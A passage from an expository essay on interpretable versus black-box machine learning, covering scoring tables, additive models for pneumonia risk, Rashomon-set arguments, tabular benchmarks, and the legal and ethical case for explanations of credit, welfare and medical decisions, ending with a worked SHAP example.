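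She admits that interpretable models take more expertise and computing to build, but considers this a small burden compared with the harm a flawed model can do. She suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This rule seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence needed to debate the ban.

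### A model that fits on a card

Rudin gives an example of a scoring table that an algorithm called RiskSLIM produced from data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison:

| If the person... | Points |
|---|---|
| has at least 2 prior arrests | +1 |
| has prior arrests above a second, higher threshold | +1 |
| has a prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
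| is 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| is 40 or older at release | −1 |

| Total score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 22-year-old with exactly two prior arrests, neither under a local ordinance, scores 2 and has a predicted risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record would score 0 and have a predicted risk of 26.9%. Anyone can redo this sum, including the person being scored, who can object if the number of arrests is wrong.

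The table looks like a rule of thumb, but finding a good one is hard. The algorithm looks for the model $f$ that minimises

$$\text{error}(f) + \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where the size is the number of rows and $\lambda$ sets how much error the developers will accept to save one row. If error means the share of training cases that the model gets wrong, then with $\lambda = 0.01$ the algorithm adds a row only if it corrects at least 1% of them. RiskSLIM uses a smoother measure of error and allows whole-number points from −10 to 10. With 20 possible inputs there are about $3 \times 10^{26}$ candidate tables, so the algorithm has to rule out most of them without looking at them. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build such a table by hand.

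A related algorithm, CORELS, produces if-then rules. The three rules it found in data from Broward County, Florida, predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Their error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. This reflects badly on COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with a machine learning algorithm. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods did no better than interpretable ones at predicting re-arrest.

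### Adding up curves

A scoring table is crude, since a person's risk does not suddenly fall on their fortieth birthday. A *generalised additive model*, or GAM, replaces each row of the table with a curve. Scoring tables are a special case of GAMs, as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) notes. The version that Caruana and colleagues used for the pneumonia patients has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

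where $p$ is the probability of death, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age. The last sum covers a few pairs of inputs whose effects depend on each other, and people can view each pair as a coloured map. With these pairs the model is called a GA²M, and without them it is an ordinary GAM. The pneumonia model has 46 inputs and uses 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

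To make a prediction, someone reads a number off each curve and adds them up. The baseline is −2.197, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else about the patient contributes nothing, then

$$-2.197 + 0.35 + 1.00 = -0.847, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.847}} \approx 0.30$$

so the model puts the risk of death at about 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, the age curve gives −0.27 instead, and the risk comes to about 19%.

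The curves also show oddities in the data. The curve for heart rate is flat between 40 and 120 because no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The hospitals had entered normal rates as zero. The curve for age jumps at 67, perhaps because people retire around then and their habits or insurance change.

These models were also accurate. Caruana and colleagues compared AUCs on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, which was to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

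| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA²M | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The two black boxes combine large numbers of decision trees. The table doesn't include a neural network, but according to the AAAS abstract, the new model was as accurate on the pneumonia data as the best networks from the 1990s. The hospitals therefore no longer had to choose between a readable model and an accurate one, at least for this dataset.

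Logistic regression was at a disadvantage here because it used categories, such as age bands, that medical experts had drawn up. When Caruana and colleagues gave the GA²M the same categories, its AUC fell by about 0.01, erasing most of its lead over logistic regression.

The readmission model is much less readable. It has 4,456 terms, too many for a doctor to look through, so Caruana and colleagues show the six that add most to a given patient's risk. For one patient, these were six drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. A doctor can check those six terms, but the whole model fails Lipton's test of simulatability because nobody could work through it by hand.

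### Was the asthma pattern a mistake?

The GA²M again rated patients with asthma as lower risk, along with those with chronic lung disease. Caruana and colleagues suggest deleting such a term or redrawing its curve by hand, and present the ability to make these edits as a major advantage of interpretable models.

London replies that the model had made no mistake. It estimated how likely patients were to die given the care that hospitals normally provide, and with that care asthmatics really were at lower risk. Such a model could be useful, for example for finding patients who need more than standard care. But the team wanted to know who would be in danger without hospital treatment, and they could not learn that from the data. London concludes that developers should establish which question they can answer with their data and use the model only for that. He adds that if the data had included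 more detail about each patient's treatment, even a simple model would have learned that asthmatics are in great danger without intensive care.

This reply also counts against the proposed repair. Everyone in the dataset received some treatment, and the sicker patients probably received more. The curves for age and fever therefore describe risk under treatment just as much as the asthma term does, but they look sensible, so nobody would think to edit them. A doctor also can't work out from the data what the corrected asthma term should be. Deleting the suspicious terms could leave a model that looks fine but still predicts risk under treatment, which isn't what the doctor needs to know.

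But London's rule requires someone to notice that there are two questions. In the 1990s, the team noticed because they read a rule about asthma. They could in principle have worked it out from how hospitals treat pneumonia, and a prospective trial might have exposed the problem, though perhaps only after some asthmatics had been sent home. Readable models seem useful here for discovering that a dataset doesn't fit its purpose, but less useful for repairing it.

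### Why a simple model might be just as accurate

Rudin argues that a table with five rows could compete with a neural network because data usually fail to single out one best model, leaving many good ones to choose from. She does not assume that nature is simple.

The set of good models has a name, the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models under consideration and $\hat{L}(h)$ the loss of model $h$, meaning how badly it does on the data. If $h^*$ is the model with the lowest loss, the Rashomon set is

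$$\{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \leq \hat{L}(h^*) + \epsilon\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small margin that people choose. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and loss measured as the error rate, a best error of 20% would admit every model with an error of 21% or less.

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noise can make it more likely that a simple model is about as accurate as the best one. Noise means that chance affects the outcomes, as when two patients with identical records fare differently. Suppose even the best model misclassifies 20% of patients. On 1,000 test cases, its measured error will typically be off by about 1.3 percentage points through luck alone, so many slightly different models will look equally good. If its error were 1%, luck would account for only about 0.3 points. More noise therefore tends to mean more models that are about as good as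 the best. If the set of these models is large enough, it contains whole regions of similar functions. Some simple functions will fall inside those regions if every function in $\mathcal{H}$ has a simple function close enough to it.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under stated assumptions. It also defines the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) computes the ratio for decision trees and linear models on 19 datasets and finds that it falls as the models get more complex, so a larger fraction of simple models than of complex ones are good. Someone who suspects that their data are noisy can then expect simple models to do well, without measuring the noise.

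The argument fails if either of its conditions is missing. One is missing when there is little noise. People nearly always agree about whether a photograph shows a dog, so a model can get close to perfect, and a simpler one can match it only by making almost no errors. The other is missing when simple models can't imitate complex ones. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for patients who are old, have kidney disease *and* take a certain second drug. A GA²M combines inputs only in pairs, so it can't represent this properly. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when interactions among many inputs dominate, although they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

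A large Rashomon set also doesn't guarantee that any model in it is easy to interpret. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that differ only in random features of their training, such as their starting weights. On easy image datasets, such as handwritten digits, all of the models came within a small margin of the best. On more complex datasets, the set grew more slowly as the margin widened. But if the models are all neural networks of the same design, none is easier to interpret than the rest, even on the easy datasets where all of them did well.

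Finding a good simple model can be computationally very hard, even when one exists. Rudin rightly says only that a large set "probably contains" interpretable models. The theory is a reason to look for one, but researchers can tell whether they have succeeded only by testing the model they find.

### The price of interpretability

Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, turn the trade-off into something people can calculate. They choose a measure of how hard a model is to interpret, $C(h)$, such as the number of inputs it uses, and set a limit $\ell$. The price is the accuracy lost by staying within the limit, which one can write as

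$$\text{price}(\ell) = \min_{h:\, C(h) \leq \ell} L(h) \;-\; \min_{h} L(h)$$

They give the toy example of predicting a child's age from height and weight. With all the inputs rescaled, the best linear formula is

$$\text{age} = 2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight}$$

and its average squared error is 0.25. If a model may use only one input, the best choice is height with a coefficient of about 1.27, and the error works out at about 0.42. The price of using one input instead of two is therefore about 0.17.

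The example also shows why counting inputs is an imperfect measure of interpretability. Heavier children are generally older, yet weight has a negative coefficient because it corrects for what height has contributed (statisticians call this a suppressor variable). A reader could easily take the formula to mean that older children weigh less. Bertsimas and colleagues make a similar point with two decision trees that classify irises. Both have three splits and make the same number of errors, but one starts with a split that is fairly accurate on its own, and the other starts with a split that makes little sense until the reader reaches the end. They therefore propose measures that also account for how a person would read the model step by step.

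How much accuracy is lost by requiring an interpretable model therefore depends on the particular constraint and dataset. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, argues that a trade-off arises only if the Rashomon set, the models whose performance is within $\epsilon$ of the best, contains no interpretable model. The choice of $\epsilon$ therefore partly determines whether there is a trade-off. An error rate one percentage point higher might be negligible for recommending films but unacceptable for detecting cancer.

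A constraint can never improve the best achievable loss in theory, because the unconstrained set already includes every constrained model. But training may not find the best unconstrained model, or may fit the quirks of its data, which is how a GA²M could beat a random forest on the pneumonia patients. Fazelpour also criticises an inference he attributes to London, that a less accurate model leads to less accurate decisions. A hospital uses a model together with its staff and procedures, so if a readable model helps them catch errors, decisions might improve even though the model alone is slightly less accurate.

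### Measured gaps on tables of data

The evidence Rudin relied on in 2019 compared simple models with boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. Boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees, were for years the standard black box for tables of data. Since 2019, developers have introduced *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. Given a new table, the network uses the labelled cases to predict labels for the rest, without further training.

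On some problems, an interpretable model is about as accurate as its rivals. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models that use answers to a health survey to screen for heart disease. The interpretable one, an *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), is a popular type of GA²M. It scored 0.8430, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree method, and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would not matter, and by that standard the EBM was no worse than any of its rivals, as Rudin would predict for a noisy outcome with meaningful inputs. The EBM was also faster, taking 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took 1,154 seconds.

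Averages over many datasets look different. *TabTune* (2025) reports that tabular foundation models typically beat boosted trees by 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. *TabArena* (2025) is a benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a method gains points by beating others. In its first results, boosted trees were close behind the leading neural networks. By November 2026, foundation models had pulled far ahead, according to the leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets in Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), *TabAbax*. These are some of its entries:

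| Method | Elo | Comparisons won | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 95% | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 92% | 8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 62% | 17% |
| EBM (interpretable) | 1,254 | 45% | 21% |
| Linear model (interpretable) | 988 | 19% | 34% |

The last column is roughly how much a method's error would fall, on average, if its user switched to the best method for each dataset. The bottom three rows are for tuned versions that combine several models. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM have almost the same rating (1,192 and 1,184).

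Elo depends on how often a method wins, not by how much, so it can make tiny differences look large. The last column is a better guide to how much accuracy is lost. The EBM was only a little behind boosted trees, which fits Rudin's claim quite well, but the best foundation models were well ahead of both. If error means 1 − AUC, reducing it by a fifth would raise an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92, which could matter in a cancer clinic. "No accuracy lost" was a reasonable summary for many tabular datasets in 2019, but it is now out of date as a general claim because black-box models have improved.

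The EBM's score may also overstate the accuracy of interpretable models. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and maps in models like the EBM are often too jagged to interpret meaningfully or check against expert knowledge. He restricts every pairwise map to a single smooth bump. On six benchmarks, his models were about as accurate as standard GAMs and came close to GA²Ms. Making an EBM readable might therefore lower its accuracy further, though apparently not by much.

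However, benchmarks like TabArena use fixed datasets, so they don't measure the benefit Rudin found in New York, where people read the model and then improved the data. There is also relatively little evidence about interpretable methods as a group. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) points out that most benchmarks focus on general-purpose algorithms, and compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets.

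It might be possible to get some of the advantages of both. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that reads a table and produces the curves of an additive model. The network that produces the curves is a black box, but people can follow the additive model that makes the predictions. This wouldn't help where an additive model is too restrictive.

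### Images and text

Nobody seriously proposes a scoring table for images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a short list of important pixels would explain nothing. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in accuracy here, but she favours neural networks whose last steps people can follow. One such network classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training images. It might match a bird's head to that of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, then add up the similarities to choose a species. Rudin reports that these networks are approximately as accurate as the black boxes they are built from. The comparisons are part of the calculation rather than a post-hoc explanation, but nobody can follow how the network calculates similarity.

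Grote's assessment of health care centers on the distinction between strong and moderate interpretability. Strong interpretability means using a simple model, such as a regression or a decision tree, while moderate interpretability means building some readable parts into a deep network. He doubts that the strong kind is feasible for many clinical tasks, since nearly all recent breakthroughs in medical imaging came from deep learning, and he thinks a simple model is unlikely to match a network that does a task extremely well.

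Grote is more hopeful about the moderate kind of interpretable model. BagNets, for example, classify a picture by adding up evidence from small patches, and they came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. His main medical example is a network by Barnett and colleagues that judges breast lesions by comparing them with typical cases, using regions that radiologists had marked. The radiologists reached an AUC of 0.91, and the network scored about 0.07 lower. Grote notes that it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have done, so the example doesn't show how much accuracy was lost by making the network interpretable. He also suspects that the method works best where doctors already know what to look for, and he asks whether a display of important regions built into a network differs much from one added afterwards.

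Text is an even harder case for Rudin's position. A readable model can add up a weight for each word, which may be enough to filter spam. But it doesn't account for word order, so it can't distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Grote notes that deep learning greatly outperforms other methods on language benchmarks. There is no comparable simple model for translating a document or answering a patient's question, so insisting on one would mean giving up the task.

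Grote still prefers interpretable models in medicine, even if they are somewhat less accurate. He would rather have a model that people understand reasonably well and that performs steadily across hospitals than one that excels under certain conditions but can fail badly elsewhere. He argues that some top scores in medical imaging come from fitting the benchmark too closely, so interpretable models may sacrifice less accuracy in practice than the measured gap suggests. This is plausible, but it depends on interpretable models being steadier, which Grote presents as their promise rather than an established result. He accepts that the dispute over the trade-off is empirical and that new black-box models could prove him wrong.

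## Reasons owed to the people a decision affects

Rudin and Grote prefer interpretable models largely because people can find the faults in them. Another argument for explanation is that institutions owe reasons to the people they make decisions about. This argument would apply even if a black box had no more faults than a scoring table. A bank may be able to show that its model predicts defaults extremely well across thousands of customers, but a rejected customer cannot learn from this whether her data were correct, what she could do to get a loan next year, or whether the rule that excluded her is reasonable.

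In 2009, Washington, D.C. began rating teachers with a complex proprietary model called IMPACT and using the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Good evidence that the ratings were accurate would have partly answered her, but no teacher could have used it to show that her own rating was wrong.

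### The right to explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2021) argues from cases like this one that people have a moral right to explanations. On her account, a right limits what decision-makers may do. Justifying such a limit requires showing that it protects an important and widely shared interest, does so better than the alternatives, and isn't too burdensome.

Vredenburgh calls the interest *informed self-advocacy*. It covers having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and holding decision-makers to account when they apply them wrongly. Josef K., in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, can do none of this, because the authorities arrest and eventually execute him without telling him the charge. Vredenburgh limits the right to high-stakes decisions by hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*,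 Lazar makes the related argument that people must be able to know about and challenge governing power.

To contest a decision or comment on a rule, Vredenburgh argues, people need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they also need to know what generally leads to the result the rule rewards, such as loan repayment. Neither explanation requires anyone to trace a particular decision through a model's parameters.

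Her best example is an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading a person's annual income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claimed benefits. The algorithm would credit her with $1,000 in every fortnight and might conclude that she had claimed too much. Once campaigners publicised the method, people with irregular work could correct these mistakes without an explanation of their own notice. But this rule was crude enough to state in one sentence, and it is less clear what campaigners could have publicised about a neural network.

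Vredenburgh acknowledges that a true explanation may be too complicated to use, that a simpler one may be false, and that writing one for each person would cost too much. She proposes requiring only high-level descriptions of the rules and providing free experts to help people use them. Welfare caseworkers used to do this job. When Indiana tried automating its welfare system, applicants got "failure to cooperate" notices and had nobody to ask which document or signature was missing.

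If a decision imposes serious harms or distributes entitlements, she would prohibit opaque procedures that leave people no chance to learn how to comply. For benefits that people compete for, she would accept more abstract explanations, as long as they leave everyone equally well placed. She would also let institutions decide with a complex algorithm and explain with a simpler one that approximates it, so the usual objections to post-hoc explanation apply to her view. Another difficulty is that sometimes nobody can state the criteria in advance, as in choosing the most promising candidate for an unusual job. An explanation that applicants can rely on and check may require fixing the criteria, which may make the choice worse.

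### A refused loan

*The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) describes how American lenders explain their decisions to the people they turn down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, a lender must give specific reasons and can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. Federal regulators supply a sample form with 24 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "no credit file", and advise that listing more than four is unlikely to help. Choosing which ones to list can be arbitrary. If an applicant is a single point short, an improvement in any factor would have been enough, so every factor is equally a principal reason.

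Suppose Anna applies for a loan at a bank that requires 200 points, and she scores 190. Her notice gives two reasons: a missed payment on another loan, which lowered her score by 20 points, and "length of residence".

If Anna never missed a payment, she wants to *correct an error*. The notice helps her do this because it identifies the entry to check. Another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her see her credit report and dispute it. Without the false entry, she would score 210. She doesn't need to know how the model works, and no statistic about its accuracy would have revealed the mistake.

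If the missed payment is really hers, she wants to *change the outcome*, and the notice may mislead her. "Length of residence" sounds like advice to stay where she is. But Selbst and Barocas cite a real scoring system from the years after the 1974 Act that awarded these points:

| Time at present address | Points |
|---|---|
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |

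Applicants did not get back to 39 points until they had lived at the same address for seven and a half years. If Anna's bank uses this system and she has lived at her address for two years, she gets 27 points. The notice is true, but staying another year, the obvious response to it, would gain her nothing. Moving house would gain her 12 points at once, enough for the loan if nothing else changed.

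Anna would get more help from a *counterfactual explanation*, which states the smallest change that would have led to a different result. Someone would still have to define "smallest", for example by deciding whether moving house is a smaller change than earning another $200 a month. Selbst and Barocas object that such explanations teach people to follow the rules without asking whether the rules are justified, and so shift responsibility for bad results from the designers to the people affected. It would be absurd for Anna to move house just to satisfy a formula, since moving would make her no more likely to repay. Vredenburgh partly avoids this problem by asking for explanations of what helps people repay, but these would be less useful for getting a loan where the bank's formula is based on something else.

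Anna might also want to *judge whether the rule is fair*. The notice barely helps, because the bank doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against her. Even the full table wouldn't be enough. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which people can't follow, from nonintuitive ones, which people can follow but can't make sense of. Anna can follow the table and still not know why someone who moved in last month counts as a better risk than she does, or whether that reflects a real pattern or a quirk of the data.

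People usually rely on intuition at this point, as the pneumonia team did with asthma. Intuition is little help when a pattern is merely strange. If the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would have had little idea how to interpret it. Selbst and Barocas therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including what they considered and rejected. Discrimination is even harder to detect from one notice, because a bank that used a stand-in for race could truthfully give it as a reason. Anna would need to know how the bank had treated other applicants.

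### What the law requires in Europe and the United States

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute over whether this amounts to a right to explanation, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to the data. Saying how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. If the agency thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which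 weighs the competing interests. Under this ruling, Anna could learn how her address affected her score, though not necessarily why the bank thought it should.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of those decisions. Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements, including Article 13, until as late as December 2027 for uses like credit scoring, so anyone relying on the Act will need to check which dates are in force.

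American law on medical software focuses more on whether clinicians can review a recommendation than on whether patients can demand reasons. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on it. The Food and Drug Administration revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. A black box that fails the review condition is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its maker has to satisfy the regulator in other ways.

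### Explanation as respect for patients

Some ethicists think that a doctor who relies on a black box gives worse care even if its advice is accurate. Patients who get bad news often want to know how the doctor can tell. Explaining this may persuade someone in denial to accept treatment, and it is a way of treating the patient as a partner. Patients also need reasons when they choose between treatments, because of the hidden value judgements that worried Véliz and colleagues. Some evidence also suggests that patients stick to a treatment better when their doctors answer all their questions.

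The argument has two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box like a spellchecker, confirming its suggestions from her own knowledge. She may also use one if the patient consents and is so ill that there is little to lose.

London's example of lithium is an obvious objection, since doctors prescribe it without knowing how it works. But they do know why they are prescribing it to a particular patient. They know that her moods are unstable, that trials tested lithium on people with the same problem, roughly who those people were, and how many of them improved. A doctor who follows a black box doesn't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

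This difference is real, but it matters much less if the model has been tested in the way London wants. If a trial had shown that patients like this one did better when doctors followed the model, the doctor could say so, much as she can with lithium. The reply is stronger when a model recommends a drug that nobody has tested for the patient's condition. What the patient is asking also matters. A doctor can usually explain a drug's benefits and side effects without knowing why a model suggested it, but she can't explain a diagnosis if the model's output is her only grounds for it.

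### Explanations that are insincere by design

Babic and Cohen agree that people need reasons they can act on, but deny that post-hoc explanations provide them. They imagine a law school that selects students with a small neural network, using only their undergraduate grades and their scores on the LSAT, an admissions test. The network's boundary between acceptance and rejection is a curve, but the school explains its decisions with a straight line that fits the curve well near the average applicant. Someone with a very high LSAT score of 175 who relied on this line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4.

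The school could fit a separate line for each applicant, but then two applicants who compared their explanations would find that it had given them different rules. Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere by design, and compare the software to a court clerk. A prisoner asks why a judge refused her parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells her she was refused because she doesn't have one. That explanation fits the data, but an explanation based on their all wearing blue T-shirts might fit too, and the prisoner could spend a year studying for a diploma that won't help her get parole.

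Babic and Cohen discuss a different view from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, who thinks that people are owed a justification, which need not be the actual cause of the decision. If a bank can truthfully say that an applicant's income was too low, that is a legitimate reason even if the model gave more weight to something else. Appeal courts similarly examine a judge's stated reasons without asking what really moved the judge. Babic and Cohen reply that the law tolerates this because people can't reliably know their own motives, whereas anyone can read the reasons of an interpretable model. They also imagine a judge who cites lack of remorse to give Black defendants longer sentences, but never does this to white defendants. The pattern would be racist even though each sentence had an acceptable justification.

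The charge of insincerity is too broad, although it fits reasons picked only because they match the result. A curve has different slopes at different points, so two applicants can get different explanations without either being false. The school could also avoid the mistake about grades by running the network itself on the same applicant with higher and higher grades until it accepted her. Babic and Cohen don't object to letting people experiment with a model in this way, although they think the benefits are limited.

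They propose that developers use an interpretable model unless there is evidence that a black box would suit the task better. They would not ban black boxes in general, but they would give up some accuracy, perhaps even a lot, for interpretability in criminal justice and the allocation of scarce organs. Nicholson Price, who reviewed their article for Jotwell in 2025, adds that the problem remains with generative AI, because a user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but has little reason to trust the reply.

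### What giving reasons achieves in law

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, find four functions that giving reasons serves in law. A judge who has to write down her reasons thinks more carefully and decides better. The losing side can use these reasons to prepare an appeal. Giving reasons also acknowledges the autonomy of both the judge and the people before her, and makes the court's authority easier to accept.

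Requiring reasons improves decisions largely by putting pressure on a person who cares about her reputation and what her colleagues think. That pressure has no effect on an algorithm, so an explanation produced after a prediction can't improve it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also expect such explanations to be of little help with appeals, because a chart of feature attributions gives an expert a clue to investigate but means little to most other people. They also doubt that a machine can acknowledge anyone's autonomy.

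They think machine explanations are all too good at the remaining function, strengthening authority. People comply with a computer's request more readily when it comes with a justification, even an empty one. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, could write coherent explanations for wrong answers. Explanations may therefore persuade people to accept decisions they ought to challenge.

This is a serious risk, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues probably underestimate how a duty to explain affects the people who build the algorithm. When Congress made lenders give reasons, it expected the duty to discourage discrimination. Selbst and Barocas observed in 2018 that credit models still seemed fairly simple and tended to use inputs with an obvious connection to default, such as past payments. They thought these laws were the likely cause. If they are right, the duty to explain did change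 decisions, by changing which models lenders were willing to build. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues mention this kind of influence but suspect that it is weak. They also admit that they have no alternative.

### Audits, appeals and compensation

Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No Right to an Explanation* (2025) that a general right to explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. People might do better with audits of the whole system, a human who can overturn its decisions, and compensation when it harms them.

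Audits are better than explanations for finding discrimination. As a rule of thumb, American employment regulators suspect it when an employer hires people from one group at 80% or less of the rate for the most successful group. A firm that hires 30 out of 100 men and 20 out of 100 women hires women at 67% of the rate for men, and may have to justify its methods. None of the 80 rejected women could have discovered this disparity from an explanation of her own case.

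Vredenburgh agrees that such evidence should trigger a duty to explain, but argues that evidence alone is not enough. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer turned him down. He had bipolar disorder, and learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the worst result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be illegal discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people would not have known what to do with the same evidence. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score, for example, may not realise that the employer was using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure.

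People who can appeal a decision still need an explanation of it. As Vredenburgh points out, an explanation can't get a decision overturned without an appeals process, and a right of appeal does little for people who can't tell whether they have grounds to use it. A human could review every refusal without waiting for an appeal, but the reviewer would need some reason to disagree with the model.

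One advantage of compensation is that it need not depend on anyone understanding the model. A patient who suffers because of a wrong diagnosis can point to the harm. Compensation would work much less well for Anna, who would have to show that she would have repaid the loan, which nobody can find out because the bank didn't lend her the money.

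## Whether the quality of an explanation can be measured

Someone who uses an explanation to correct an error or contest a decision needs the explanation to be right about the model. Critics of explainability say that nobody can check whether it is. If they are correct, Anna's bank could send her any plausible list of reasons, and no test would show that the list was wrong.

In 2017 the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of explanation quality into three kinds (summarised in Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, *Position*, 2026). An *application-grounded* test gives explanations to experts doing their real work, such as radiologists reading scans, and measures how well they do it. A *human-grounded* test gives laypeople a simplified task, such as guessing what the model will output. A *functionally grounded* test applies a formula to the explanation and the model,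 without human participants.

Researchers seldom test explanations with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. More of them, 56%, claimed to have tested faithfulness. The group checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. Wrong answers at that rate could make up most of an 11% figure, so both 11% figures are rough. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share of papers that tested with people at 0.7% for the past decade, and cites a survey of 300 conference papers in which the share was one in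 five. The surveys covered different sets of papers, but in each one only a minority had tested with people.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, and 23.5% had either not tested faithfulness or assumed it. They most often chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented. Even so, about three quarters said explanations had helped at least moderately. People who liked explanations may have been more willing to answer the survey. It is also hard to know how much the respondents' satisfaction shows about the quality of the explanations if so many of them could not tell whether the explanations were right.

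### SHAP, LIME and the deletion test

Most of the people in that survey had used feature attribution. Besides LIME, the best-known method is SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing winnings among players who cooperate. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give the score of input $j$ as

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

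where $d$ is the number of inputs, $S$ runs over every set of inputs that leaves out $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when it has the real values of only the inputs in $S$. In words, SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over all the orders in which it could have revealed them.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income and payment record. To find its output when an input is missing, SHAP fills the gap with values from other applicants and takes the average. For one applicant, this might give:

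| Inputs revealed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Income | 120 |
| Payment record | 130 |
| Both | 160 |

If income comes first, it adds 20 points and the payment record then adds 40. If the record comes first, it adds 30 and income adds another 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives income 25 points and the record 35. These add up to the 60-point difference between this applicant and the average one. With 20 inputs there are over a million possible sets, so in practice the software uses a sample.

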